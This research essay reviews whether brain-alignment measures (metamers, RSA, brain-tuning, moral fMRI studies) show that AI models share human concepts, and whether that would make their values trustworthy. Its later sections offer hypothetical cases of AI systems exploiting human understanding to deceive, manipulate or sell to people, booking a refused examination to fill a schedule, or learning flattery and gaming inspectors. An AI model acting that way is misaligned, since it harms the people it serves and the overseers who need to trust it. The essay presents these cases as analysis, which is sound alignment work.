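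People then sorted the images into 16 categories. If a network discards only details that people ignore, such as the lighting or the dog's pose, its metamers should still look like dogs. Metamers from early layers did, but those from the last layers often looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell almost to chance (about 6% with 16 options). The same happened with networks trained to recognise spoken words and vision networks trained without labels.

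When Feather and colleagues ran the experiment, four of the first five vision networks they tested ranked first, second, fourth and eleventh on a benchmark of how well models predict neural activity, the usual standard for judging models of the brain. Across models, those that scored higher on the brain benchmarks did not tend to have more recognisable metamers, and some changes that made metamers easier to recognise did not improve neural prediction.

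A network could do well under RSA and still have very different categories from people. At its last layers, the distance between the network's representations of a dog and a patch of noise can be almost zero, but an experiment that uses only photographs never measures that distance.

A metamer shows that a network's category includes images no person would put in it, though not how often the network will misclassify ordinary photographs. One objection is that it doesn't matter how a network represents images nobody will ever photograph. People's perception also fails in odd conditions, and researchers can't search for human metamers in the same way because they can't read out a whole brain. But Feather and colleagues used a fairly lenient test, since people only had to recognise the metamer as a dog, even if it looked different from the original.

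How strange a network's metamers look also depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for images that differ as much as possible from the original but still produce the same response. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more accurately than they recognised ordinary metamers. So the set of images that a network can't tell apart includes recognisable pictures, which makes the network look more sensible, but it also includes noise.

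*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) is more encouraging for the idea of convergence. It confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but when the researchers made one image match several networks at once, the result could look natural. Feather and colleagues had already found that people recognised a network's metamers more easily if other networks recognised them too. Both results suggest that each network has its own peculiarities and that what networks have in common is closer to human vision. Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, which alignment researchers have cited as evidence for natural abstractions, supports the same conclusion. However, an image that has to match several networks has less freedom to differ from the original, so it might look closer to it whatever the networks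 share. Matching the same number of units in one very wide network would be a useful control.

### Which gaps remain in newer models?

Most of the detailed results come from ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and VGG-16, which are all far behind current systems, so some of the gaps may have closed. Gemini's dimensions already included more about shape and spatial arrangement than ChatGPT's. But in a small comparison of 2,171 odd-one-out questions, Du and colleagues found that GPT-4 still differed notably from people.

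Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a vision network's size and design had almost no effect on how well it matched people's similarity judgements, but its training data and objective mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A later study, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that a broad class of large vision models still failed to capture the hierarchy of people's concepts, in which a terrier is a dog and a dog is an animal. Retraining on human judgements helped.

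Studies from 2025 support the findings that single vision networks still have late-layer metamers that people can't recognise, and that language models trained on text alone still miss sensory parts of concepts. The second finding may matter less in practice now that leading models also learn from images. All of these studies predate the frontier models of 2026. Anyone could repeat the odd-one-out task on those models because it needs only their answers, but metamers and brain scores require access to a model's internal activity.

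### Tests that bear on concepts

A similarity score computed from familiar photographs doesn't directly test how a system treats unusual cases or uses its categories, but other experiments can.

New cases are most informative when researchers choose them to separate features that usually go together. For injury and consent, they could add operations that patients had agreed to, which score high for injury and low for lack of consent, alongside examinations that patients had refused. With enough of both, the two features no longer correlate, and researchers can distinguish a system that relies on one from a system that relies on the other. Mahner and colleagues similarly searched for pictures on which people and the network disagreed, and found the cages that their other methods had missed.

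Rare cases need a separate score, because an average would hide a complete failure on the case of most interest. One refused examination among 101 acts lowered the RSA score by only 0.05. Brain recordings are a poor source for a separate score, because measuring the response to a single unusual item takes many repeats. Asking people what they think would usually be cheaper and clearer.

Interventions test how a system uses a representation. A researcher can change one fact in a story, such as whether the patient agreed to the examination, and keep everything else the same. If the system's judgement doesn't change, it isn't using consent in that judgement, however well its activity matches a brain. A researcher can also suppress the activity that seems to represent consent and check whether the system stops distinguishing the welcome examination from the refused one. If it still distinguishes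 them, the result is harder to interpret, because the system may hold the same information elsewhere. Mahner and colleagues took a step in this direction by removing dimensions from their summary of the network's choices, but they didn't change the network.

Fodor and Lepore give a reason to run such tests on the whole system. Suppose a certain pattern of activity in a small brain makes an animal flee. If the same neurons were part of a larger brain, with the same connections to one another but new connections to everything else, the same pattern might have a quite different effect, or none.

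## Does making a model more brain-like make it behave more like a person?

Researchers can test whether a model's resemblance to the brain affects its behaviour by changing the resemblance and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Some have trained models to match brain recordings more or less closely. Others have trained models on people's similarity judgements, which are evidence about human behaviour rather than about brains.

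Almost any extra training changes a model, so these experiments need a control in which the model learns from some other target. The kind of behaviour that changed also matters, because a model might start to group things more like people do, or get more answers right, without acting more like a person.

### Training language models to lose their match

Shen and colleagues suggested that models might need to become more brain-like to gain higher capabilities, but they only observed the two rising together. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, came closer to testing this by removing brain alignment from existing models. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show.

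They gave each model two output layers. One continued ordinary word prediction, while the other learned to predict brain activity from the model's representations. Normally, training would adjust the whole model to make both predictions better. Here the researchers reversed the correction that the brain layer passed back to the rest of the model. In simplified form, each step changed the model's weights by

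Δθ = −η × ( 0.1 × ∇L_words − 10 × ∇L_brain )

L_words is the error in word prediction, L_brain is the error in brain prediction, and η is the step size. L_brain is based on the squared correlation between predicted and recorded activity, because a strongly negative correlation would still carry information about the brain. Training kept improving the brain layer's ability to extract information about brain activity, while changing the rest of the model to remove that information.

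The control models went through the same procedure on the same text, but with the brain images in shuffled order. Merlin and Toneva compared a model with its control only if the two predicted words about equally well and the control matched the brain significantly better. They then tested both on more than 200 data sets covering meaning, sentence structure, word forms, discourse and reasoning. For each data set, they trained a small classifier on each model's activity, for example to tell whether "A sketch of lights do not appear" is grammatical.

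Overall, the copies that had lost their brain match did significantly worse. The details varied a good deal.

| Model and recordings | Where the control was significantly better |
|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | All five areas |
| BERT, radio stories | Meaning and sentence structure |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | Meaning and sentence structure |
| Llama, radio stories | Sentence structure and word forms |
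| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | No single area (overall difference, p = 0.055) |
| GPT-2, radio stories | No consistent result; the training removed less of the match |

When the researchers averaged over all six combinations, no single area showed a significant fall. The scores also count how often one copy beat the other, so they don't show how large the losses were.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for maintaining linguistic competence, which is too strong. The shuffled control makes it unlikely that fine-tuning in general did the damage, but a brain layer trained on shuffled images can learn almost nothing about how the stories relate to the images, so there was little information for fine-tuning to remove from the control model. The other copy lost whatever information about the stories helped predict the readers' brain activity, which naturally included grammar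 and meaning. If the brain layer worked mainly by detecting nouns, training would remove information about nouns and a classifier for parts of speech would get worse, even if the model had nothing else in common with a brain.

A stricter control would use the same procedure to remove information that predicts something non-human but equally tied to the text, such as another language model's activity. If this harmed the model just as much, brain activity would be just one of many signals that carry information about language.

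The experiment is also weaker evidence about behaviour than it seems. The classifiers measured how easily linguistic information could be read from the model's activity, not how well the model used it. Both copies predicted words about equally well. A model can therefore lose much of its brain match and still perform the task it was trained for, at least on text like the stories in the experiment.

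### Training speech models on brain recordings

The opposite intervention is brain-tuning, which means continuing a model's training with brain recordings as the target. Speech models are good candidates because two of them no longer predicted activity in later language areas once Oota and colleagues removed simple features of the sound.

*Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) tested brain-tuning on Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the encoder half of Whisper, each with about 90 million parameters. The brain data came from eight people who each spent about 6.4 hours in a scanner listening to 27 stories. A linear layer predicted their brain activity from the model's representation of the last 16 seconds of sound. Brain-tuning uses the prediction error to update both the linear layer and the speech model, whereas an ordinary encoding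 model updates only the linear layer.

For Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, brain-tuning raised the match with late language areas by about 30%, on a story left out of the training. Whisper's overall match did not improve significantly. The researchers also repeated Oota and colleagues' test, removing each simple sound feature and measuring the percentage drop in the brain score:

drop = 100 × (B_original − B_remaining) / B_original

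A fall in score from 0.20 to 0.05 is a 75% drop. After brain-tuning, the drop in late language areas was significantly smaller for all three models, so their match to brain activity there depended less on sound alone.

The models also got better at practical tasks, including transcribing speech, recognising spoken commands, and choosing which of 46 actions a request called for (such as setting an alarm in response to "Wake me up at eight o'clock"). The exception was recognising the speaker's emotion, at which one model got slightly better and the other two got slightly worse.

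Moussa and colleagues tried several other training targets, and the results for Wav2vec 2.0 help to show where the gains came from.

| Training target | Effect on practical tasks |
|---|---|
| Matching brain recordings | Better on most tasks |
| Brain recordings in shuffled blocks | Worse |
| The same audio, without brain data | Almost no change |
| Activity of a larger speech model | Little help with the tasks that gained most from brain-tuning |
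| Activity of GPT-2 or Llama 2, given the same stories as text | Better on two tasks |

The second and third rows show that the gains did not come just from more training or more audio. The last row shows that some of the gains did not require brain data. The two tasks that Llama 2 improved were the two that brain-tuning had helped most, and Llama 2 helped slightly more. A target rich in linguistic information was enough for those gains, though this target still reflected human influence because Llama 2 learned from human writing.

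Brain recordings improved a wider range of tasks than the text models did, which could mean that they contain something a text model lacks. But the recordings included the auditory cortex as well as language areas, so they carried information about both sound and meaning. A useful control would be to combine activity from Llama 2 with a description of the sound, which might improve just as wide a range of tasks.

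It is also unclear how much the two tasks with the largest improvements depend on meaning. In one, the model had to identify which speech sounds occurred in a clip. In the other, it had to tell whether a sentence came from a set written to bring out accents, a set written to cover many sounds in few words, or a more varied set. Moussa and colleagues argue that meaning must help with these tasks because training on text models helped. However, a text model's activity also shows which words occurred, and knowing the words makes their sounds much easier to identify.

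Their test of word similarity bears more directly on concepts. They compared how close a model placed words that sound alike, such as "divine" and "divide", with how close it placed words related in meaning, such as "divine" and "god". Speech models usually place the words that sound alike closer together. After brain-tuning, the difference narrowed in the later layers of the two models they report. The models then grouped words more sensibly, though the researchers did not compare this with how people group the same words.

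Brain-tuning helped larger models less. The amount of brain data stayed the same as the models grew, so more recordings might have restored the gains. Or larger models may learn much of the same information without brain data. A brain-tuned HuBERT came close to an ordinary version more than three times its size, which fits this second explanation.

Merlin and Toneva also brain-tuned their text models. The tuned copies outperformed the shuffled controls in every setting, but the controls were not a neutral comparison because they had undergone training designed to remove a brain match. The tuned copies outperformed the original models in most settings but did worse in some.

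For vision, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, review earlier attempts to align image models with recordings from the visual cortex. They describe moderate gains in robustness, the ability to keep recognising things when images become noisy or unusual. These gains weakened for categories and kinds of images outside the brain data.

### Training on human judgements of similarity

Researchers can also train a model directly on people's judgments of which things are alike. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* did this to teach vision models the hierarchy of categories that they often miss. One image classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the images had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

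Human judgements are too expensive to collect for millions of images, so the researchers first made a teacher. They took a large vision model, SigLIP, and learned a transformation of its representation *x*,

x′ = Wx + b

so that similarities between the transformed vectors reproduced people's odd-one-out choices for 1,854 objects. A penalty discouraged changes that would rearrange near neighbours. The teacher chose the same odd one out as people in 61.7% of cases, compared with about 66.7% for the best possible score given how much people disagree.

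The teacher then judged sets of three photographs from ImageNet. For each set, it gave a probability *p* that each pair belonged together, and the researchers trained other vision models to produce similar probabilities *q* by reducing

Σ p × log(p / q)

If the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, this quantity is 0.20. It is zero when their probabilities are identical.

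To test the result, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. Some sets of images required fine distinctions within a category, and others broad comparisons between very different things. As a control, the researchers also trained the student on a version of the same teacher that had not been adjusted to human judgements. The table shows agreement with the majority of people on the broad comparisons, where guessing would score 33.3%.

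| Vision model | Original | Taught without human judgements | Taught with human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, an image classifier | 35.5% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP, small version | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

About two thirds of ViT-L's gain also appeared in the control, which used no human judgements, so most of it came from copying a better model. For the small SigLIP, less than a quarter of the gain appeared in the control. DINOv2 got worse in the control, so its improvement depended on the human data. In a follow-up on cases where a model trained with human judgements disagreed with one trained without them, every participant agreed more with the model trained with them. This is good evidence that human-specific structure contributed to the change.

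The trained models agreed with the majority more often than one person typically does (61.9%). A majority vote averages out individual oddities, so this does not make the models more human than people. The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. Before training, it had little relation to how long people took to make the broad comparisons, but afterwards the correlation was roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

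These changes affect how a model groups things, so they concern concepts more directly than the brain-tuning results do. The lizards, for example, moved closer to other animals. But a model may not need special training to group things as people do. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025, agreed with the majority on 61.3% of the broad comparisons, about as often as one person does.

Accuracy improved as well. When each category had only one labelled example, the trained models did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. They were also better at recognising unfamiliar members of a category, such as poodles after learning "dog" from Dalmatians. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers. Results were more mixed for corrupted images and artistic renditions, where SigLIP models got slightly worse.

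A gain in robustness doesn't by itself show that human structure was responsible. Pogoncheff and Beyeler trained small networks to cope with noisy and blurred images, then used CKA to train other networks to match the first networks' similarity structure, using only clean images. In one set of tests, this raised the second group's average accuracy across clean and damaged images by 4.5 percentage points. The training used no brain recordings or human similarity judgements, so a good similarity structure can evidently come from a non-human teacher.

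### When being less human-like also helps

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 existing vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They found that models closer to people did not always learn better from a few examples. Their evidence is correlational because they did not train any model to be more human-like.

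They began with a theory about a teacher who describes a new object by comparison, for example by saying that it is more like a cat than a car. Let ε be the probability that the learner's representation disagrees with one of the teacher's comparisons. With *n* familiar objects in *d* dimensions, the number of comparisons the learner needs grows in proportion to

d × log n / [ 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) ]

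The learner needs about 1.9 times as many comparisons with 10% disagreement as with none, and about 8.4 times as many with 30%. At 50%, the comparisons carry no information. At 90%, the figure falls back to 1.9, because a learner that knows the answers are usually reversed can flip them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which medium agreement is worst.

The models appeared to follow such a curve. The most human-like models learned best from few examples, but the least human-like did better than those near the average. Robustness tests gave similar results. The table shows the average accuracy of five models in each group, using the measure of human-likeness that separated them most.

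| Test images | Most human-like | Near the average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most classifiers | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and statues | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Five models are a small group, and the differences across the full set were smaller. A model's distance from average human-likeness, in either direction, explained about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example. The correlations with robustness were only about 0.1 to 0.2 after adjusting for each model's ordinary accuracy. The link with learning from few examples was also weaker for pictures of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs people had judged.

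The data don't test the theory very directly. In the theory, models learn worst when they agree with people on half of all comparisons, but in the data the low point is the average of the 491 models, which need not be the same. A model unrelated to human judgement would agree about half the time, so the theory predicts it would learn badly. The least human-like models learned well, which the theory can explain only if they systematically reversed people's judgements. Another possible explanation is model design, since all the BEiT models, a family of image transformers, matched people very poorly but learned well from few examples.

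Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-likeness is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. A correlation is weak support for "sufficient", but "not necessary" seems right. If so, one can't infer from a model's good performance that it has human-like concepts. They add that for tasks such as predicting protein folding, a model should match the physical laws involved, not people's intuitions.

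### Conduct is a separate test

A brain score alone can't show whether the information a model shares with the brain is useful. The interventions suggest that it is, since removing this information made linguistic information harder to read out, and training on brain recordings improved several speech tasks. Training on human similarity judgements also changed how models grouped images that were not in the human data. This last experiment used no brain recordings, but it provides the strongest evidence for a specifically human contribution.

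Researchers could test the brain's contribution more fairly by training copies of one model to match different targets of equal size and quality, such as brain recordings, human similarity judgements and another model's activity. They could then compare the copies on cases where ordinary models and people disagree, for example by checking whether a vision model's "animal" dimension still responds to cages, or whether people can recognise more of its metamers.

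Those would still be tests of concepts. The experiments above measured what models could classify, transcribe or predict, not how they would choose to use that ability. Fine-tuning on brain data recorded while people made moral judgements comes closer to conduct, but judging an act is a different task from choosing one. A model could learn that examining a patient who has refused belongs with other wrongs, and still book the examination when a clinic told it to fill the schedule.

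## Would human-like concepts be a reason to trust an AI system's values?

Some AI safety researchers think that a model with human concepts would be easier to make trustworthy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Similarity to the brain shows that a model has human concepts, including moral ones.
2. A concept that the model already has is easier to teach it about, or to point to when setting its goals.
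3. Training is therefore more likely to give the system the goal that people meant, and less likely to give it something that only resembled that goal in the training data.

The conclusion is about probabilities, so one system that understands people and mistreats them would not refute it.

The researcher Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea defended a version of this argument in online discussions. He expected good evidence that models represent the concepts that matter for AI alignment, and cited brain studies, including Antonello and colleagues' work on scaling. He also cited evidence that fine-tuning tends to build on features a model can already extract easily. Training should therefore favour honest strategies if the concepts needed for deception are harder to use.

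A critic accepted the point about fine-tuning but thought the brain studies were weak evidence, because they showed only that one can roughly predict brain activity from a language model. The critic wanted evidence that a model represents a particular concept very well and that this concept matters for AI alignment. The critic added that ruling out deceptive strategies would certainly help but is nearly as hard as the original problem. Cirstea replied that he had mostly meant the brain studies as examples of a method, and mentioned a project that would apply it to moral reasoning.

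### Do brain recordings reveal moral concepts?

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), a study that Cirstea supervised, Karpov, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned language models on existing fMRI recordings, on moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, or on both. The recordings were of people who read short scenarios and rated how moral or immoral each action was. The researchers then used an encoding model to predict brain activity that they had held back. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

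| Fine-tuning | DeBERTa | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.271 | 0.173 | 0.217 |
| Moral questions | 0.266 | 0.145 | – |
| Moral questions and brain recordings together | 0.273 | 0.156 | 0.213 |
| Moral questions, then brain recordings | 0.264 | 0.144 | – |
| Brain recordings, then moral questions | 0.237 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on moral questions alone helped the models answer them, and the best DeBERTa run answered 92.3% of the ordinary test questions correctly. Adding brain recordings did not reliably improve the answers, and no kind of fine-tuning significantly raised the brain score. A model can apparently get much better at judging acts without becoming more like the brains of people judging them.

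The researchers also separately scored brain regions that other studies associate with moral reasoning, thinking about other minds, language and vision. The models matched the first three groups no better than the visual regions, which were a control. The scores therefore probably reflect something general about reading the scenarios, such as how much text was on the screen, and are little evidence of moral concepts.

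This doesn't show that language models lack moral concepts. The models were small even for 2024, with between 108 and 864 million parameters, and the researchers attribute the result partly to a shortage of brain data. No later study appears to have compared a larger language model with recordings of people making moral judgements.

### Evidence from social cognition

Researchers have done more work on social cognition, which overlaps with moral judgement because people usually consider what someone knew and intended before blaming them. Scores from the language network are not much use here. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) describes clear evidence that when people think about someone's beliefs, the brain passes information from its language system to other areas, especially the right temporoparietal junction, near the right ear.

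Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, studied brain regions beyond the language network. They made six specialised versions of a language model, one of them social, either by fine-tuning the model or by prompting it to focus on a particular domain. For each domain's brain regions, they ranked the six versions by how well they predicted activity. If specialisation made no difference, the version matching the domain would rank 3.5 on average. The matching versions ranked better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and data set, and significantly so in 12.

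This suggests that models trained on text hold some of the information that people use to think about one another. But the differences were tiny, often around 0.001 in correlation for people listening to stories, and no version specialised in morality. An instruction was also enough to produce these differences. Because the score depended partly on what someone had just told the model to attend to, it is a poor guide to any lasting character the model might have.

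Brain-tuning can also improve some social skills. In *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) trained an audio and video model to predict brain activity in six people watching *Friends*. The activity came from the superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in perceiving social interactions. The tuned models got better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even with clips from *Friends* removed, but not at recognising emotion and sentiment in YouTube videos of people talking to the camera. If a gain in detecting sarcasm in sitcoms does not carry over to recognising emotion on YouTube, there is little reason to expect a gain in moral judgement to carry over from written scenarios to real decisions.

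A model's ratings can also predict brain activity while agreeing only weakly with people's ratings. In *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate how strongly characters' mental states came across in each moment of three cartoons. The ratings correlated with people's at only 0.265 on average, even after the researchers chose the most favourable time shift. Yet in one film, the models' ratings predicted activity above chance in more brain regions than human ratings did. The researchers caution that this doesn't show the models are better predictors, because they tested each set of ratings only against zero, not against each other.

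*GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* reports a more favourable result. Brain maps of social perception built from GPT-4V's ratings correlated at 0.95 with maps built from people's ratings. However, both experiments used the models' answers rather than their internal activity. They show that a model can label social scenes in a way that tracks brain activity, which is useful to neuroscientists but is little evidence of how the model represents people.

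Even a good match in a brain region for thinking about minds would be hard to interpret. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* (Malik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared brain activity with two models of how people perceive social interactions, one that picks up visual patterns and one that infers what characters are trying to do. Each model explained activity in both perceptual regions and regions for thinking about minds, even after the researchers controlled for the other model.

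### Looking for moral concepts inside the model

Researchers can look for moral concepts inside a model without comparing it to brain data. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained simple classifiers to find a direction in a model's activity for each of six moral categories, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The average cosine between two directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, so the categories were distinct but related. When a model read about a moral dilemma, its activity reflected the conflict between the categories rather than a settled verdict.

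*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) went further by altering such representations while the models were running and measuring how their moral judgements changed. This experiment is better evidence for moral concepts than any brain score so far, because it tests whether the model uses the representation. If the result holds up, the hopeful argument can rely on experiments on the model itself instead of brain similarity.

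### Does a shared concept make values easier to learn?

Suppose a model does have the relevant concepts. To link those concepts to values, Cirstea's supporters can draw on work by a group at Princeton University. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to align their concepts before anyone can align their values. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), gives a mathematical version of the argument.

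It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what someone does and infers what they want. The usual method asks which rewards *R* would best explain the person's path:

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) × P(R)

This assumes that the person understands the situation correctly. Suppose a woman would rather buy coffee from a bakery than from a fast-food chain, but the only way to the bakery is through a building that she wrongly thinks is locked. She goes to the chain, and the system concludes that she prefers it. To avoid the mistake, the system has to infer her picture of the world, M, as well:

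P(R, M | path) ∝ P(path | R, M) × P(R, M)

If the system starts with equal probabilities for the two preferences, and for whether she knows about the building, it should end up assigning a probability of only two-thirds to her preferring the chain, whereas the usual method would assign a probability of 1.

Rane and colleagues tested both methods in simulated mazes with shortcuts that some walkers did not understand. In the hardest case, a walker reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, because the other two required a shortcut. The usual method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method inferred the right one. When 100 people watched the same routes, their conclusions were much closer to the joint method's.

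The researchers also derive an upper limit on how much reward a system could lose by ignoring the person's picture of the world:

loss ≤ γ × R_max × D / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward, D is the greatest mismatch between the person's picture of the situation and the real one, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how heavily future rewards count. The factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99, so in the worst case a small misunderstanding could lead to a very large loss for a system that plans far ahead.

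This is a good argument that a system which misunderstands people's concepts will misjudge what they want, but a weaker one for making the system's own concepts human-like. In the example, the system does best if it knows both that the building is open and that the woman doesn't know this. Meeting a prerequisite also isn't enough to make a system's values trustworthy, since a system could infer her preference perfectly and then charge her more for the coffee she likes.

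Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like representations help a system to learn values. Their theory treats learning as prediction from similar cases. If a new act has similarity *c* to each of two known acts, and the known acts have similarity *p* to each other, the learner predicts

score of new act = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

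where y₁ and y₂ are the known acts' moral scores. Suppose that keeping a lost wallet scores −30, taking money from a colleague's desk scores −50, and their similarity is 0.6. A person might give charging a customer twice a similarity of 0.8 to each, which predicts a score of −40. A system that groups double charging with bookkeeping errors, at 0.2, would predict only −10. It would need to overcharge people, and get told off for it, before it learned how much they mind.

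In the experiment, people rated 50 acts for morality from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the acts were. The researchers also collected similarity judgements from language models and gave each model's judgements to a simple learning agent. At each of 1,000 steps, the agent chose an act and received a reward based on its human rating. The agents trained on 25 acts and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Agents with more human-like similarity judgements earned more reward and chose fewer acts that people had rated below 50, both during training and afterwards.

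The result mostly held for ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness, but human-likeness did not significantly help with judging how difficult new acts are. In a control experiment, the reward was the number of letters in an act's description. Human similarity judgements were no longer the best guide there, so the advantage was specific to learning what people think.

This is the best experimental support for the hopeful argument, but it doesn't involve brain recordings. Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations "helpful (although not sufficient)", and they acknowledge that they tested only a narrow set of acts with ratings from English speakers in the United States. More importantly, they built the agents to pursue reward and made the reward match people's moral ratings. The experiment therefore shows that an agent which already aims at people's approval learns faster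 with human-like concepts, but it can't show that the concepts would give an agent that aim.

### From knowing to caring

A system could have human-like concepts without having good values. A fraudster needs to understand what earns trust, what it feels like, and which small inconsistency would destroy it. Similarly, a system that accurately represents loneliness could use that information to comfort someone or to sell them something they can't afford.

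Decision theory keeps these two things apart. An agent's rating of an action depends on what it expects to happen and on how much each outcome is worth to it:

value of action = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a clinic's scheduling system could book an examination the patient has refused. Two versions of the system understand the situation equally well. Both predict that the booking will fill an empty slot, and both give a 90% chance that a doctor will examine the patient against her will. The first version assigns 1 to a full slot and −10 to an unwanted examination, so it values the booking at 1 − 9 = −8 and leaves the slot empty. The second also assigns 1 to a full slot but 0 to an unwanted examination, so it makes the booking.

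A brain score might not distinguish between systems with opposite values, even if it measured how each system values outcomes. The scores measure how a system arranges things, and reversing a list of acts ranked from best to worst doesn't change their relative arrangement. Suppose one system gives three acts the values 2, 1 and −3, and another gives them −2, −1 and 3. The distances between the acts are the same in both systems (1, 5 and 4), so RSA gives a perfect match. A regression would also predict either system's values perfectly from the other's, using a negative weight.

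People can also share concepts without sharing values. In the picture-matching experiment described earlier, other people's brains matched a person far better than any AI model did, but that similarity isn't a reason to trust a stranger with a bank card. Opponents in a war or a divorce usually understand each other's concepts but disagree about who should get the territory or the house.

Cirstea accepts that a system could represent human values without being motivated to pursue them, but he thinks the overlap probably still helps because fine-tuning favours concepts that a model can easily use. That seems reasonable. Engineers could simply tell a system that has the concept of refusal "Don't examine patients who have refused", but they would have to spell this out case by case for a system that lacks the concept. Human-like concepts also help with ontology identification, since it is easier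 to find a concept in a model that contains it.

A model trained on human writing also has accessible concepts of flattery, revenge and looking good to an inspector. If shared concepts make any human goal easier to learn, they make bad goals easier to learn too. Brain similarity is therefore not enough for training to favour the intended goal. The training data must also distinguish that goal from similar ones, for example by including cases in which the honest answer displeases the person giving the rating.

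### Byrnes's two subsystems

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers a neuroscientific reason to think that human-like concepts may come without human-like values. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts out knowing almost nothing and gradually learns a model of the world, which it uses to make plans. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that evolution mostly fixed, and it supplies the rewards and other signals that determine which goals the learning subsystem acquires. According to the essay, this is why people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

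The steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague or a reputation, so it is not obvious how someone can feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors connect the two subsystems. Each one learns to predict a particular steering signal, such as laughter, tears or a sense of reward, from activity in the learning subsystem. For example, a baby laughs at tickling because an innate circuit detects mild danger in a safe setting. As the child grows up, the assessor learns which more abstract situations have the same mixture of danger and safety, and the person comes to laugh at jokes.

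If Byrnes is right, most brain scores use the wrong part of the brain for judging values. Researchers usually compute them for the cortex, where people store much of what they have learned about the world. A model could match the cortex perfectly and still have nothing like the signals from the steering subsystem that make people care about things. Recording from that subsystem might not help much, because its parts are small and deep in the brain, and a language model may have nothing to compare with them. The model's goals, so far as it has any, come from its training.

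The division between knowledge and values is not clean. Thought Assessors belong to the learning subsystem, and cortical activity can reflect how much someone likes or fears what they see. A brain score could therefore pick up some information about a person's values, though not where those values came from. The theory is also unproven. The Asterisk essay cites suggestive evidence, including a 2023 finding that an unusually large share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if most of the brain's detailed, evolved instructions were there. But the essay says that nobody has fully worked out the circuits.

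Byrnes expects advanced AI to have a brain-like design and doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence. He concedes that if he is wrong about this, his theory has little to offer AI safety. Even then, an AI system could know what people value without caring about it, because that possibility doesn't depend on where the brain keeps its goals.

### Could neuroscience help with goals?

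*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. It sorts most of them by three aims: robustness, specification (getting a system to do what people intend) and assurance (checking that it works as it should).

| Proposal | Aim |
|---|---|
| Copy the robustness of the brain's sensory systems | Robustness |
| Simulate a brain and body from recordings of activity and behaviour | Simulating a mind |
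| Simulate a brain in biological detail | Simulating a mind |
| Build better models of human thinking | Simulating a mind; assurance |
| Fine-tune AI systems on brain data | Specification; robustness |
| Recreate the stages through which evolution produced safe behaviour | Specification |
| Work out the brain's own reward and learning signals | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI systems | Assurance |

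Fine-tuning on brain data is the proposal closest to the argument from concepts. Karpov and colleagues' null result and the narrow gain from *Friends* suggest that fine-tuning is not a practical way to instil values with current recordings. Working out the brain's reward signals more directly addresses what people want, and is close to what Byrnes recommends, but it is a much harder scientific problem. Mineault and colleagues describe many of the eight proposals as embryonic.

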